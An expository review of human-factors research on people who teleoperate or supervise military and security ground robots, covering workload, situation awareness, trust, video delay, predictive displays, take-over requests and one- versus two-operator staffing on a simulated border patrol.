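# How People Perform When They Control or Supervise Military and Security Ground Robots

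## What operators of ground robots do and how their performance is measured

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), or ground robot, is a vehicle that moves on land with nobody aboard. An operator usually controls or supervises it remotely, using a screen and hand controller in an armoured vehicle, a guard room or a trench. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, measure how quickly and safely the robot reaches its destination, how many threats the operator spots on the video, how the operator's other duties are affected, and whether the operator trusts the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong.

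The operator's job varies with the mission. A bomb disposal technician drives a small tracked robot up to a suspicious package, looks at it through the robot's cameras and uses a mechanical arm to move it or place a charge beside it. Much of the difficulty is in the last metre, where the technician must judge depth from a flat picture. A scout sends a robot ahead to look down a road or behind a building, and searches the video while trying to keep track of where the robot is and which way it faces. In resupply, the robot carries ammunition or water forward, and its operator worries mostly about ditches, mud and places where the radio link drops out. A guard whose robot patrols a fence or the edge of a base may have nothing to do for hours, then a few seconds to decide whether a shape at the perimeter is a person or an animal. In armed support, the robot carries a weapon, so the operator must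 also find a target, decide whether it is legitimate and fire.

Few operators can give the robot their whole attention. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) expected that soldiers would very likely have other tasks while operating one or more robots. This is much of the reason for interest in robots that need less driving.

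### From driving to supervising

Teleoperation means driving the robot continuously from a distance, usually by watching its camera video. In supervisory control, the robot moves by itself while the operator sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. Chen and colleagues use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of a supervisor's tasks, given roughly in order: plan the job, instruct the machine, watch it work, intervene if something goes wrong, and learn from the outcome. Poor planning and instruction lead to more work later in watching and intervening.

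A range of automation levels lies between the two. The level of automation is how much of a task the machine decides and does without the person. Researchers often describe it with a ten-step scale that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues set out in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
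| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a set time unless the person vetoes it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for that |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

For example, a platoon may need to use a robot to observe a crossroads 800 metres ahead, along a track with a fallen tree across it. At level 1, the operator steers the robot with a joystick the whole way, uses the video to pick a path round the tree, parks, turns the camera and reports by radio. The operator cannot look away for long without stopping the robot or hitting something.

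At level 5, the operator marks the crossroads on a map and approves the route that the software plots, and the robot drives off. It stops at the tree, a detour appears on the screen, and the robot waits until the operator accepts it. This is management by consent, in which the machine acts only after the person approves. Chen and colleagues place it at about levels 3 to 5.

At level 6, the same detour appears with a countdown of, say, ten seconds, and the robot takes it unless the operator cancels. This is called management by exception. The screens for levels 5 and 6 might look almost identical. But if the operator is busy on the radio, a level 5 robot stays in the open waiting for consent, while a level 6 robot takes the detour and may end up in a ditch if the route is bad.

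One robot can operate at several levels at once, for example driving itself at level 6 while its gun stays at level 1. A higher level is not always better. At level 10 the human only watches, and Chen and colleagues warn that this leads to complacency, which is checking an automated aid less than its error rate warrants. They recommend a level that keeps the operator's workload challenging but manageable and leaves the operator aware enough to do the task. Applying that advice requires measuring both workload and awareness.

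### Workload

Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up. Two operators may drive the same course equally well while one of them has no capacity left, and the difference will show only when they are given a second task. Researchers therefore measure workload separately from performance, sometimes by adding a small secondary task and measuring how much worse operators do on it, but more often by asking operators about their workload.

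The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which people fill in after a task. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly the person thinks they performed. In the full version, the person also compares the scales in 15 pairs and chooses which of each pair mattered more. Each scale's weight is the number of times it was chosen. For example, a robot operator might rate mental demand 80 out of 100, physical demand 20, time pressure 60, performance 40, effort 70 and frustration 50, with weights of 5, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 1. The weighted score is 990 divided by 15, or 66. A plain average of the same ratings is 53, so a reader comparing two experiments has to know which version each one used. *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) tested whether a shorter version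 would work, since some scales may matter less when pilots train in a simulator.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The idea came from aviation, and most researchers use the three-level form that the engineer Mica Endsley gave it. For the scout robot's operator, level 1 is seeing on the video that two vehicles are at the crossroads. Level 2 is understanding that they block the platoon's route, and level 3 is predicting that they will reach the platoon in five minutes if they move off now.

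A remote operator also has to work to know things that a driver on board feels. Riley, Murphy and Endsley (2006), in *Situation Awareness in the Control of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, list these as where the vehicle is, what it is doing, what condition it is in, how the terrain affects it and how all this serves the mission. They cite a study of simulated urban search and rescue in which most of the problems people had navigating robots came from not knowing these things.

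The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to stop the task and ask the operator about the situation. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, blanks the screens, asks questions and compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation. Each question tests a particular level of awareness, so SAGAT can show where awareness breaks down. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes an experiment by Endsley in which people who monitored a fully automated system had poorer comprehension than people who worked with partial automation or none.

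SAGAT is hard to use outside a simulator because testers must freeze the task, which is impossible in a platoon attack, and must work out beforehand what an operator ought to know. A related method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the task running. The operator accepts a question when ready and is scored on the time taken to answer correctly, though the question still interrupts the task. Green and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, found that US military testers mostly use questionnaires after the mission instead. They suggest running short side exercises or simulator sessions that can be paused.

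The best-known questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). People rate ten items, commonly from 1 to 7. Three concern the demand on their attention (how unstable, complex and variable the situation was), four the supply of attention they had to give, and three their understanding. The score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply).

If an operator with one robot gives ratings that total 15 for understanding, 9 for demand and 18 for supply, the awareness score is 15 − (9 − 18) = 24. If a second robot raises demand to 15 and the other ratings stay the same, the score drops to 15 − (15 − 18) = 18. The six-point drop comes entirely from the extra load, since the operator understands the situation as well as before.

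The overlap also appears in data. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had people watch a simulated self-driving car or drone as other vehicles closed in on it. NASA-TLX workload correlated with the demand part of SART in all six conditions, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement in rank). They also cite an analysis of ratings by licensed control room operators, in which SART's demand and supply items grouped with NASA-TLX's mental demand, time pressure and effort, while understanding was separate. It seems sensible to read the three parts of SART separately and to treat understanding as the part closest to awareness.

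Salmon, Stanton and colleagues compared SAGAT and SART in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*. Twenty undergraduates at Brunel University marked key terrain and incidents on a digital map of the campus as reports arrived from simulated agents in the field. The average SART ratings were 13.5 for understanding, 13.9 for demand and 20.15 for supply, for an overall score of 13.5 − (13.9 − 20.15) = 19.75 on a scale from −14 to 46. On SAGAT, the students averaged 11.35 correct answers out of 24. SAGAT scores correlated with the accuracy of the finished map at 0.66. SART scores did not correlate significantly with map accuracy or with SAGAT scores.

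Salmon and colleagues concluded that the methods measured different things. The content of the questions supports this, since SAGAT asked about particular buildings, roads and enemy positions, while SART items concern the situation in general. However, the result makes SAGAT look a little better than it should. The students' task was to mark buildings, routes and hostile areas on a map, and many SAGAT questions asked about the same objects, so some agreement between SAGAT scores and task performance was almost guaranteed. Nobody scored above 1 on the questions about the future, so the total score is almost useless as a measure of foresight.

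Self-ratings also miss whatever a person failed to notice, and no formula can correct for that. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which participants watched video from a drone and a ground robot on preplanned routes, taking control of the ground robot only to steer it around obstacles. Occasionally, the map icon of a target they had already found moved. Participants rarely noticed, and they noticed least often when the robot had just stopped and its status bar was flashing.

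In some trials of the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the screens were off and participants could sense the direction of approaching vehicles only through a vibrating vest. They rated their overall awareness higher in these trials than when they had the screens and no vest (23.7 against 21.3 for the car, 21.5 against 16.0 for the drone). The vest may have been clearer than four camera views, but ratings of understanding alone did not differ reliably between the two conditions, and Wang and colleagues analysed the questionnaires, not whether participants reported the hazards correctly.

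Workload and situation awareness can also vary independently within one person. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), participants ran simulated unmanned vehicles on a space station inspection task. Awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, as expected, but 30% of participants showed no link between the two on either workload measure, and half showed a link on only one. A design that cuts workload may therefore leave some operators no better aware of what the robot is doing. Good awareness does not guarantee good decisions either, so researchers cannot infer awareness from mission success alone.

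### Trust

Trust is a person's belief that the machine will do its job when the outcome is uncertain and matters. This definition follows John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described trust as an attitude. An observer can therefore see it only sometimes. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sort methods of measuring trust into questionnaires, observed behaviour and bodily signals, and distinguish the attitude of trust from the act of trusting.

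Questionnaires vary widely in quality. One common questionnaire has 12 statements, such as "The system is reliable", which people rate from 1 to 7. Many researchers write their own questions instead. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of human-robot interaction research, found that 26.5% of the studies it covered used custom questions and 20.6% used validated tools. Scores from custom questions are hard to compare across experiments.

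Experimenters can assess trust from behaviour by counting how often an operator accepts an aid's advice, checks it first or switches it off. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a security study, measured compliance, the share of the aid's alerts that screeners went along with, and reliance, the share of its all-clears that they accepted. Both figures count agreement, which can occur without trust, as when a screener spots a knife unaided and so agrees with the aid's alert.

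Chen and colleagues give a rule from decision theory for judging whether someone uses an aid well. Operators should override the aid only when their own decision is more likely to be right than the aid's. If an operator identifies 80 targets in 100 correctly and the aid identifies 90, an operator who always overrides the aid gets ten fewer right than one who always accepts its answer. People break this rule by overriding too often or too rarely. They may misjudge which of the two is more accurate, or they may know that the aid is better and override it anyway. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, participants knew that an automated target detector was better than they were, but 84% still tended to underuse it.

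A person can trust an automated aid and still rarely use it, either because they want to keep control or because they are confident in their own skill. Lee and Neville Moray found that operators tended to work by hand when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation. In experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, people who decided before seeing the aid's answer tended to stick with their own view even when it was worse, while people who saw the answer together with the picture relied on the aid too much. Chen and colleagues suggest that mental effort explains the difference, because accepting a ready answer takes less effort than reconsidering a decision.

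Conversely, an overloaded operator may accept whatever appears on the screen without much believing it. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* makes the general point that people may rely on an aid whether or not they think it is trustworthy. Rates of use and trust questionnaires are therefore each ambiguous without the other.

### What makes a study controlled

A controlled study varies chosen conditions, holds the others steady and compares measured results. For example, the same soldiers might drive the same course with two different controllers and fill in NASA-TLX after each, so that a difference between the scores is some evidence that the controller affects perceived workload. If one platoon tries a single robot on an exercise and fills in NASA-TLX afterwards, the score may be useful to the designers, but they have nothing to compare it with.

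A comparison of two controllers is more informative if half of the participants start with each one, because practice improves performance with the second controller and fatigue worsens it. Wang and colleagues had each display come first for a third of their participants, but they did not systematically balance the order of the car and the drone, which depended on scheduling. Order could therefore explain part of the difference they found between watching a ground vehicle and watching an aircraft, although the gap in workload was large.

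In the study by Salmon and colleagues, all 20 students did the same task, and the researchers examined which scores were correlated. This is a fair way to compare questionnaires, but it cannot show that better awareness caused the better maps.

With their sample of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so they could easily have missed a moderate link between SAGAT and SART. For the same reason, a study of 18 or 20 people that finds no difference between two robot interfaces is weak evidence that they are equally good. The correlation found in the sample of 20, 0.66, is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.85. Reporting mainly the results that pass the test also exaggerates effects, because in a small sample only overestimates tend to pass. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance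 Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, make this criticism of an earlier synthesis of research on situation awareness and performance, and it applies to single experiments too.

Many of these experiments use volunteers from a university campus. Wang and colleagues, for example, recruited postgraduate students and research staff aged 24 to 35. Students have the same basic limits of attention as soldiers, so if a second task ruins their driving, it will probably hurt a soldier's too, though perhaps not by the same amount. Green and colleagues note that experienced operators pick out relevant information faster and with less effort, but can also miss or misread things that contradict what they expect. A student sample can therefore make a robot look harder to run than a trained crew would find it, and hide mistakes that only a trained crew would make.

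## Driving a robot by video link, and watching it drive itself

Remote driving is harder than driving from inside the vehicle because the operator sees less of the ground, and sees it after a delay. Prewett, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Managing workload in human–robot interaction*, reviewed dozens of experiments on people operating real and simulated robots. In one of these, a 2002 driving experiment, people who saw the route only through an indirect view drove more slowly and made more errors than people with natural vision.

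### What the camera leaves out

A driver sitting in a vehicle sees most of the half-circle ahead, while a camera with a 60-degree lens shows a third of it. A rock one metre to the side of the camera's line of travel leaves the picture while it is still 1.7 metres ahead, so the operator has to steer past it from memory.

Small robots also carry their cameras close to the ground, which makes the ground ahead look flatter. A ditch one metre wide and ten metres ahead fills about one degree of the view from a driver's eye height of two metres. From a camera half a metre up, it fills a quarter of a degree, or about three rows of pixels if the picture is 640 pixels wide. Operators missed ditches in the fence patrol experiment described in the next section.

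A flat picture also gives poor cues to size and distance. Catrambone, Lipinski and colleagues (2014), in *Soldier Cognitive Processes*, explain that people need extra mental steps, which take time, to turn a flat image into a scene with depth. Operators make up for the missing depth and side vision by turning the camera and looking from several angles. They also cannot feel the vehicle turn or lean.

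Operators can easily miss tilt because a camera fixed to the hull leans with the robot, so a dangerous side slope can look like level ground. Prewett and colleagues include two experiments that compared this view with one that stays level when the robot tilts. Operators with the level view made fewer errors and felt more confident in one experiment, and worked more efficiently in the other.

Catrambone and colleagues watched and questioned experienced instructors at Fort Benning as they drove the US Army's XM1216, a small tracked robot that can climb stairs. While steering, the instructors had to describe what they saw to a leader who could not see the video. The researchers warn that operators may give incomplete or wrong descriptions when a tricky manoeuvre takes up their attention. Their report gives no error rates, so it is more useful for understanding why operators struggle than how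 much. The Army planned to have soldiers run the robot as an additional duty rather than assign dedicated operators.

Better displays help, within limits. Across ten experiments on the width of the view, Prewett and colleagues found mixed results that favoured a moderate to wide view over a narrow one. A narrow view tended to raise workload ratings more than it hurt performance, and in one experiment a wide view made more people motion sick. In another experiment, adding a map to the video speeded up navigation. Stereo displays, which give each eye its own picture, usually reduced errors, though in one experiment with a robot arm people did better with flat pictures than with 3D ones.

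Poor video adds to these problems. At 20 km/h, a robot moves 22 centimetres between frames at 25 frames a second, and 1.1 metres at 5 frames a second. In one experiment in the review, cutting the frame rate from 25 to 5 frames a second made no significant difference with drones but lowered the share of targets people hit when using ground robots.

### Delay

The camera, video software, radio and screen each add delay, and the operator's command then has to travel back to the vehicle. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) gives a way to measure two delays together: the time from an event in front of the camera to its appearance on the screen, and the time from a movement of the operator's controls to the matching movement of the vehicle. It also cites network measurements in which variation in the delay was a main obstacle to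 remote driving over mobile networks.

Suppose the video delay and the command delay add up to half a second, and the robot is moving at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres a second. It covers 2.8 metres during that half second. If the video delay is 0.3 seconds, the operator sees the view from 1.7 metres back, and the robot travels another 1.1 metres before a command reaches it. An operator who needs one second to notice a hole and react adds 5.6 metres. The robot travels about 8.3 metres after the hole appears on camera before it begins to brake.

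Delay also makes operators oversteer. The operator sees the robot drifting left and steers right, but the screen doesn't show the turn yet, so the operator steers harder. If the robot is turning at 20 degrees a second, half a second of extra steering swings it 10 degrees too far, which puts it 1.8 metres off line after another 10 metres. The operator then corrects the other way, and the robot weaves. Experiments cited in *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) found that a mismatch between steering and the resulting change of heading disturbed operators more than a mismatch in the control of speed.

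Operators slow down so that the robot covers less distance during the delay. When the delay is long, many make a small move, stop until the picture catches up, and then move again. This is safe but slow, and it may leave a military robot standing in the open.

*Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation* (2022) cites research that found people can notice a delay of 10 to 20 milliseconds in a virtual environment. A noticeable delay may not make people drive worse, however. Prewett and colleagues could not identify the delay at which performance starts to fall, because experimenters had used such different delays and systems. They suspected that performance holds steady up to some point and then drops quickly.

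Newer tests also found that delay makes driving worse. In *Physics-Informed LSTM-Based Delay Compensation Framework for Teleoperated UGVs* (2024), every operator took significantly longer to finish a track when there was a delay. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), an operator without assistance failed to keep the vehicle in its lane as delay and speed rose. The track tests in that paper ran at only 0.65 to 1.2 metres a second, roughly walking pace.

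Prewett and colleagues advise designers who cannot remove a delay to keep it constant, so that operators can learn it. The evidence for this is thin. In one experiment with a simulated ground robot, operators were faster and made fewer errors when the delay was fixed. In another, people using a headset to find their way through a virtual environment were slower and made more errors when the delay was constant than when it varied. The advice to train operators with the delay present has better support, since people improved with practice in several experiments.

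### Predictive displays

A predictive display shows the operator where the robot probably is now. The software estimates this position from the delay, the robot's last reported speed and heading, and the commands the operator has sent since. In the example above, it would draw the robot 1.7 metres ahead of the viewpoint in the video, turned to reflect steering that the video does not yet show. The operator steers the drawn robot, which responds immediately.

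A simple predictive display improved performance by a significant 20% in Dybvik's experiment with 57 participants, which is described in the 2022 paper on predicted trajectories. Results were better in a computer simulation in *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021). With a round-trip delay of 500 milliseconds, the path driven with either of two predictive displays overlapped the path driven with no delay. Gains with real operators are less consistent. In the 2024 study in which delay slowed every operator, software that predicted the delayed signals significantly shortened track times for only two of them.

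Prediction works worst in the conditions where off-road drivers need it most. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) explains that a predictor built on a model of the vehicle loses accuracy on slippery ground or in a crosswind, because the vehicle no longer moves as modeled. A predictor that learns from the vehicle's recent motion instead takes time to settle. If the drawn robot's position drifts from the real one's, the operator steers by the wrong position.

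A predictive display also cannot show what the camera has not yet sent. If a soldier steps out from behind a wall, the operator will not see this until the video arrives, however accurately the display predicts the robot's position. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) makes this point about displays that draw markers over old video, and tests video-generating models that produce the missing frames. Such a model can continue the motion of a person already in view, but it would have no reliable way to predict the appearance of someone out of sight.

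### Guidance points in the Chinese semi-desert

Another way to deal with delay is to let the robot steer, because its own sensors have almost no delay. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Guidance Point Generation-Based Cooperative UGV Teleoperation in Unstructured Environment*, using a converted off-road vehicle 5.1 metres long on semi-desert tracks in north-west China.

The vehicle scans the ground with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and builds a map of an area 65 by 30 metres, divided into 20-centimetre squares. The map records the probability that each square contains an obstacle. The software finds lines down the middle of the open ground, uses their ends as candidate guidance points, and draws a path to each one over the video. The operator taps a path on a touch screen and the vehicle follows it. If the operator has not chosen another path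 by the time the vehicle nears the guidance point, the software picks the candidate that needs the gentlest turn. If there is no candidate, the vehicle stops.

Three men and one woman, aged 23 to 30 and all experienced in remote driving, drove three closed routes in daylight. The vehicle was limited to 55 km/h on the first two routes and 40 km/h on the third. Each operator practised, previewed the route on a digital map, and drove it once with a steering wheel and pedals and once with guidance points. The speeds below are averages over the four operators, converted to km/h. The last two columns show how much the vehicle's rate of turn varied around its average, in degrees a second. Lower figures mean steadier driving.

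| Route | Manual speed | Guidance-point speed | Gain | Turn variation, manual | Turn variation, guidance points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.96 km | 20.9 | 22.5 | 8% | 1.04 | 0.76 |
| 2.4 km | 27.1 | 28.1 | 4% | 2.74 | 2.94 |
| 3.4 km | 29.4 | 31.5 | 7% | 1.59 | 1.02 |

The gains are small, although the method "significantly increases the speed", according to the abstract. On the longest route, they would take about a minute off a 14-minute drive. In 10 of the 12 comparisons of an operator's two drives on the same route, the drive with guidance points was faster, but one operator drove the 2.4-kilometre route 19% more slowly with them. With guidance points, the vehicle also turned less steadily on that route but slid sideways slightly less on all three.

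Zhu and colleagues report averages without a significance test. A paired t-test on each operator's average gain over the three routes gives a p-value of about 0.09, so chance could explain the difference. Practice could also explain it, because anyone who drove manually first would have known the route better the second time. The operators drew lots for the order in which they drove, but the paper does not describe balancing the order of the two modes.

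All four operators finished every route safely in both modes, so the experiment found no difference in serious errors. The paper concludes that guidance points reduce workload, which is plausible because operators tap a path now and then instead of steering constantly. However, the experiment did not measure workload, either with a questionnaire or with a second task.

The most useful result may be the explanation of why manual drivers were slower. Both modes reached similar top speeds on straight sections, but manual drivers could not hold those speeds for long because delay made the vehicle harder to handle. They also slowed for bends because the video showed too little of what was around them. A gain of a few percent is also harder to achieve over several kilometres of real off-road track than in a car park. By comparison, *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), a field study in which 18 people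 drove full-scale vehicles remotely, used a circuit about 40 metres long and 10 metres wide.

### Teleoperation against a robot that follows a route

Speed is only one reason to let a robot drive itself. A scout also has to search, which the Chinese experiment didn't require. Chen, Drexler and colleagues tested driving and searching together in their 2008 paper, *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaisance Mission*. Chen also led the 2010 review of supervisory control discussed in the previous section.

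Sixty-four students from the University of Central Florida and the US Military Academy each ran four simulated missions of up to 20 minutes through the same town. They drove the robot with a joystick in two missions, and in the other two it followed a planned route and paused at four checkpoints. In one mission of each pair, software scanned the checkpoints and listed the people it found, both enemies and friends. The students had to identify targets at the checkpoints and spot threats along the way. Some also had to reset drifting gauges, listen for a radio call sign, or both. Four times per mission, the students answered a SAGAT-style question about the situation.

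Teleoperation raised the students' workload. Their weighted NASA-TLX scores averaged about 59 across the groups when they drove and 51 when the robot drove itself. They also did significantly worse on the situation awareness questions when they drove, but this effect was weaker. Driving mode accounted for about 9% of the variation in situation awareness left after the other factors, compared with 35% for workload. Chen, Drexler and colleagues suggest that steering drew attention away from the surroundings.

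The driving mode did not significantly affect the share of targets that the students identified at the checkpoints. They may have kept up their performance on this main task by working harder. The software's list of people mattered more to students with the radio task, who found about 90% of targets with it and 82% without. Students without the radio task did about equally well either way, at 86% and 89%. The list also cut the students' workload by about 6 points when the robot drove itself, but by only about 2 when they were steering.

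Students who rated themselves good at focusing and switching attention spotted more threats along the route when they teleoperated, while those who rated themselves poor at it spotted more when the robot drove. A self-rating would be a weak basis for an army to choose operators or decide who gets the more automated controls. Students with better spatial ability had better situation awareness. Average arousal, calculated from the time between heartbeats, did not differ between conditions.

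The robot in this experiment followed its route without getting stuck or needing rescue, so the students never had to deal with a failure of the automatic driving. The workload reduction of about 8 points is therefore close to a best case.

### Requests to take over

Some real robots stop and send a take-over request, a message that prompts the operator to decide whether to let the robot continue by itself or to drive it. Andersson and Othman (2026) studied these requests in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, for a company developing a search-and-rescue ground robot.

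Thirty-three people aged 19 to 58 watched videos of a robot carrying supplies, with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. In one mission the robot made every decision and they could only watch. In the other it stopped in front of a possible obstacle, a truck or a pile of logs, and they chose between "Continue Autonomously" and "Take over". In the trials that counted, the ground camera always showed a clear path, but in half of them an earlier drone photo showed the path blocked.

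Participants took over in 7.6% of decisions when the two views agreed and in 31.8% when they conflicted. The way was in fact clear when the views conflicted, so all of those take-overs were needless, caused by information that was a few seconds out of date. Participants took 3.6 seconds on average to decide, and conflict between the views did not significantly lengthen this time. That result is doubtful because in three of the four kinds of video the drone photo appeared several seconds before the request, so people could start thinking early.

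Participants felt more responsible for the outcome when the robot asked them for help (3.85 against 2.94 on a seven-point scale). They also rated the system as less reliable, although the situations were the same. Andersson and Othman think this was partly because a request for help looks like a weakness, and partly because the video ended at the decision, so they never saw the robot get through.

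Their workload did not differ between the two missions, at about 6 on a 20-point scale of mental demand. This is little evidence of how demanding it is to take over, because choosing "Take over" ended the scene and nobody ever drove. The experiment also compares two kinds of automation without a teleoperation condition, so it cannot add to the Army's comparison. Its findings on the drone are more useful. Only three participants said they would prefer a system without the drone's view, even though it had misled them, and several wanted to know how old its pictures were. Andersson and Othman recommend displaying the time gap between drone and robot.

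### What the operator needs to see

The participants in Gothenburg had to resolve conflicting information from two cameras. Off road, the operator and the robot's software may disagree about whether the robot can cross the terrain. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how robots assess this, and argues that the operator of a remote-controlled robot needs to agree with the robot's judgement.

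The operator and the robot's software work from different evidence. Software that relies on the shape of the ground may class a bush as an obstacle because it sticks up, while a person recognises it as something to drive through. The same software can class mud as safe because it is flat. The robot may also have measured a slope that looks level on the operator's screen. An operator who cannot see why the robot stops at a bush may start overriding it, including when it has stopped for a good reason.

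One measure proposed by Feng and colleagues compares the limits beyond which the operator and the robot refuse to drive. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the gap between the two limits to a chosen range. If the operator would refuse side slopes above 15 degrees, the robot refuses them above 25, and the range is 40, the score is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. This robot will drive on slopes between 15 and 25 degrees, where its operator would not, so an operator who is watching closely will intervene there repeatedly. Feng and colleagues present all their measures as preliminary.

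They also compare ways to show the operator how the robot judges the ground. An overlay of passable and impassable ground needs little radio bandwidth, but doesn't show how risky a passable patch is. A map that gives every patch a graded difficulty score contains more information, but can overwhelm the operator. Coloured zones that mark the type of ground and the software's uncertainty fall between the two in detail. When the robot drives itself, the operator mostly needs to know why it chose a path and when it needs help. When the operator drives it directly, hazard markers on the video are more useful, because the operator still makes every steering decision.

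### What handing over the driving gains and costs

The clearest gain from letting the robot drive itself is that it frees the operator's attention. Operators who are not steering have a lower workload, and in the Army experiment they also knew more about the surroundings. This matters most to a soldier with another job, such as a gunner who also teleoperates a robot. Handing over the driving also reduces the effect of delay. If the operator chooses a point 30 metres ahead, a robot moving at 20 km/h covers only 2.8 of those metres during a half-second delay, and it does the fine steering itself with up-to-date data. Prewett and colleagues include an experiment with three levels of control, from manual driving to automatic travel between waypoints, in which more automation led to fewer errors, faster completion and less harm from delay.

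The main drawback of automation is that people know less about the machine. In another experiment in the review, on the control of a complex system, more automation improved performance and cut workload but made people less aware of some of the system's functions. When the automation failed unexpectedly, people who had kept more control did best. This need not contradict the Army result. Someone who stops steering can pay more attention to the street but has less reason to notice how the robot is handling the ground, and operators of the Army's robot never needed to notice that.

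Warnings can make up for part of the loss. Prewett and colleagues describe a test in which robots drove themselves between waypoints, and the automation became a major obstacle if it did not warn operators of failures. Operators depended on it when they had a second task, which is when it is meant to help. Prewett and colleagues generally recommend that the person choose the action and the machine carry it out. The guidance-point system fits this fairly well, except that it chooses for an operator who is too slow.

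The robot is also likely to hand back control in the worst places, where its software could not find a way through. After minutes of not driving, the operator then has to work out which way the robot is leaning before moving it, and teleoperate with the same narrow view and delay as before. The students in the Army simulation never had to do this, the participants in Gothenburg stopped at the decision, and the drivers in China did not have to rescue a stuck vehicle. All three experiments therefore leave out the time and errors of this handover.

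## One operator or two on a border fence patrol

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), an Israeli team, used a simulated border patrol to test whether one person should both drive a robot that could not drive itself and search its video, or whether two people should split the jobs. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports the results alongside three studies of drone operators. The team ran all four studies in a mock-up of a military control room, with experienced operators rather than students.

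### Three ways to staff the patrol

The ground study used reservists from an elite engineering unit with two to six years' experience of military ground robots. The robot moved along the fence at 7 km/h, with one camera for driving and another for examining the fence. Each trial lasted about an hour and included 100 events, which were obstacles in the robot's path, hazards on the fence or faults in the vehicle. On average, an event occurred every 36 seconds, or every 70 metres.

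Six reservists worked in pairs. One person drove and checked the vehicle for faults while the other watched the fence. Three reservists did both jobs alone, and the same three also watched the cameras of five robots at once without driving any of them.

| Measure | Two people, one robot | One person, one robot | One person watching five robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify an obstacle | 4 s | 7 s | 5 s |
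| Obstacles missed | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Time to identify a fence hazard | 3 s | 9 s | 4.5 s |
| Fence hazards missed | 2% | 5% | 3% |

People who did both jobs alone took about 9 seconds to identify a hazard on the fence, three times as long as pairs. A robot moving at 7 km/h travels about 17 metres in 9 seconds, compared with 6 metres in 3 seconds. People working alone also missed at least twice as many obstacles and hazards as pairs. People who watched five robots came close to the pairs on every measure.

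In the pairs, an observer who spotted a hazard had to tell the driver, who then had to stop the robot, and this often took too long.

### Why one person struggled with both jobs

Porat and colleagues explain that driving and searching need different skills, and that switching between them is very demanding for the operator. The simulated robot had no automatic driving, so somebody had to steer it constantly. An operator who looked at the fence camera for two seconds would drive the robot nearly four metres without seeing the track. A person watching five robots also has to switch between pictures, but the task is the same in each, and no robot goes off course because the observer is looking at another.

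The team planned the studies around a model by Mary Cummings and colleagues, which divides control of a vehicle into three nested loops. The innermost is controlling its motion, the next is navigating between points, and the outermost is managing the mission and cameras. The innermost loop takes the most attention, so one person can run several vehicles only if automation does most of the inner-loop work. The lone fence operator had to work in all three loops, while the person watching five robots worked only in the outermost.

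The detection times probably overstate the effect of divided attention. Lone operators sometimes failed to notice a ditch, which stopped the robot, and Porat and colleagues note that these stops greatly lengthened the times.

In all three set-ups, the only obstacles anyone missed were holes or ditches, which the researchers call pitfalls. Ditches are hard to see from a low camera, and even the pairs, with one person driving full time, missed some.

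The team then designed new displays for the driver. Side cameras widened the view, a "width pole" display helped the driver judge the vehicle's width and so whether it would fit between a post and the fence, and a path predictor drew a virtual path to follow. The path may also draw the driver's attention to the ground ahead of the wheels, but none of the displays detects ditches. In an initial trial, drivers navigated faster and more accurately with the new displays. Porat and colleagues give no figures and say the displays need further assessment, but they expect them to be especially useful when the video is delayed.

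### How far the fence results go

The ground study had only three pairs and three participants in each of the other two set-ups, and Porat and colleagues report no significance tests for it. If half of the 100 events were obstacles, the three lone operators would have missed about nine of 150 obstacles and the three pairs would have missed four or five, a difference that could easily be chance. The 6-second gap in the time to identify fence hazards is more convincing because it is twice the larger of the two standard deviations.

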